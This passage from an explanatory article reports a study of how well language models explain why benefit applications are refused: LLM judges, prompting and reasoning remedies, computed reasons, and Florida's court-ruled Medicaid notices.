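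Using a language model as the judge did not solve this by itself. Three judges rated explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 and scored only 56% to 62% on the same measure. They did much better when asked whether changing exactly the cited facts would lead to an approval. GPT-6 Luna scored 97% and Gemma-4-31B 92%, though Qwen3.8-27B scored only 67%.

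These results support the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable* that explanations should be judged by whether people can act on them. They also show that an agency cannot assume its judge is good enough. It would have to test the judge against the right answers for a sample of refusals, and if it can calculate those, it can calculate them for every refusal.

### Better prompts, more reasoning or computed reasons

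Arunkumar V tried several remedies on three of the smaller models. The table shows how often the models' explanations gave recourse when a refusal had several reasons.

| What the model received | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard request | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Request to tell the person what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Request to name every rule behind the refusal | 79% | 84% | 55% |
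| The smallest sufficient change, already calculated | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Every reason, already calculated | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking the model what the person should change made almost no difference, because the model still has to find all the reasons for the refusal before it can give good advice.

Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule raised the results of 14 open models by between 14 and 61 percentage points. The commercial models, which had little room to improve, gained up to 5 points. The explanations became longer, and most of the smaller models also cited more facts irrelevant to the refusal, which could waste an applicant's time.

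Most of the smaller models did better when they could write as much as they liked to the person who made the request. When three of them did the same task with a limit of two to four sentences, nearly all of the gain disappeared. A short box on a form could therefore make a model's explanation worse.

Reasoning before answering raised the scores of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. With both reasoning and the request for every rule, two of these models scored 97% and 98%, but 84% and 90% on refusals with four or more reasons. On those refusals, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 76% to 78%.

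All three models in the table did best when given the computed reasons. Even then, about 14% of the facts Gemma-3-12B cited belonged to none of them, so an agency would still need to check the finished letter. The software that read the explanations sometimes missed facts, which may account for part of the remaining shortfall.

### Following the advice exactly

Recourse validity is a lenient measure. The explanation about student work hours would pass because it mentions full-time study, even if it gave the student the unhelpful advice to work more hours. Arunkumar V therefore used software to extract the changes each explanation proposed and rerun the rules with exactly those changes.

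When the three smaller models had to tell the person what to change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed a specific change. Following the advice led to an approval only 17% to 21% of the time. Even among recourse-valid explanations, the advice worked in only 59% to 64% of cases.

In a test of 13 models, two of them commercial, explanations addressed to the applicant gave working advice in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The prompt for these explanations asked why the request had failed, not what to do next, so some may have offered no advice. Nobody checked by hand whether the software extracted the proposed changes correctly.

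The study used six language models in place of real applicants to read the explanations and choose which facts to change. When given one correct reason for the refusal, the models chose changes that dealt with every reason in only 1% to 4% of trials. When given all the reasons, they did so in 11% to 96% of trials. A real applicant might notice the second housing rule on the application form, or phone the office and ask, but might also give up after the first refusal, which the study could not measure.

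### Letting the rules produce the explanation

The study's main recommendation is to build explanations from the decision rules and use the language model only to put the results into words. Dana Reed's food allowance shows how this could work.

Suppose the clerk added the funeral account to Reed's savings and also typed the wrong lease date, so that Reed seems to have lived in the state for one month. The trace now contains two failures: residence of 1 month against a minimum of 6, and savings of $3,400 against a limit of $3,000. Software passes both to the model, which writes the letter. A second program checks that the letter includes both rules and all four figures, and sends a fixed template instead if any are missing.

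Reed can then dispute both mistakes in one appeal. If the letter mentioned only the savings, Reed could prove that the funeral account does not count and still be refused again because of the date. The old EMYCIN method of reporting only the first failed condition has the same weakness.

Finding the reasons for a refusal is simple when each rule can cause one on its own, because the software only has to list the rules that failed. When rules interact, the software has to search for combinations of changes that would lead to an approval. The largest system in the study had 5,376 possible files, few enough to check them all. An agency with many more rules would probably need a solver.

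The computed explanation can only be as detailed as the rules in the software. The study treats owning a home "with no exception" as a single fact. But the regulation, eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, waives the restriction if the family is offering the home for sale, or if a co-owner from outside the household lives there. A family might therefore only need to put the home on the market to avoid the restriction. An agency would have to record each exception separately to give this advice.

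Changing one fact can also change another. If the family sells the home, the proceeds would presumably count toward its assets and could put the family back over the limit. The rules in the study let each fact change independently, so they would not account for this.

Sometimes nothing the applicant can change would reverse the refusal. If facts such as immigration status stay fixed, this is true of 86% of the possible public housing refusals with several reasons, again counting every combination equally. The study did not test whether models tell applicants this. An agency could also identify these cases by calculation, and an applicant who was told would know that the only options were to dispute the facts or look for other help.

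This design may not need a language model, because a template can print a list of computed reasons without leaving any out. MYCIN did something similar in the 1970s. A model could make the letter easier to read or translate it, but the study did not measure either benefit. The strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse in 99% of cases by themselves, but an agency using them would still need the computed reasons to find the letters that were wrong.

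### Whether the forms have room

Agencies' existing software may be unable to give every reason for a refusal. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) describes how Florida told people that their Medicaid coverage was ending. The state's software, which dates from 1991, tested the non-financial conditions first. If a person failed one, the software stopped without checking their income, so it could not have reported an income problem as well.

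If a person failed because of income, the software next considered them for a more limited program that covers people only in months when they have enough medical bills. This deleted the failed result, including the code for "income too high", and a caseworker had to re-enter the code. Caseworkers handled about 600 cases a month, had little training in what the codes meant, and did not review the notices before they went out.

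The screen had room for three reason codes, which could be too few, since people in the hardest cases in Arunkumar V's study needed to change 4.5 facts on average. In Florida, though, inaccurate codes probably did more harm than the lack of space. Some people who lost full coverage because of their income were given the reason "You are receiving the same type of assistance from another program." A notice could also list several family members without making clear which reason applied to whom, and it did not give the income figure or the limit that the state had used.

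Florida had planned to redesign these notices in the sixth year of a $183 million modernization project. In January 2026 the court ruled them unconstitutional and ordered the state to include more specific information about income calculations and eligibility standards (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate*, 2026). The state then took only months to change them (Venkatasubban, *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the ruling on November 4 (National Health Law Program, *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*).

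People may not read a list of nine reasons, and according to the CFPB's commentary on credit notices, listing more than four is unlikely to help. Arunkumar V suggests that an explanation that omits some reasons should at least disclose that more than one applies. An agency with room for only three reasons could add a line such as "Your application failed five rules, and correcting these three will not be enough."
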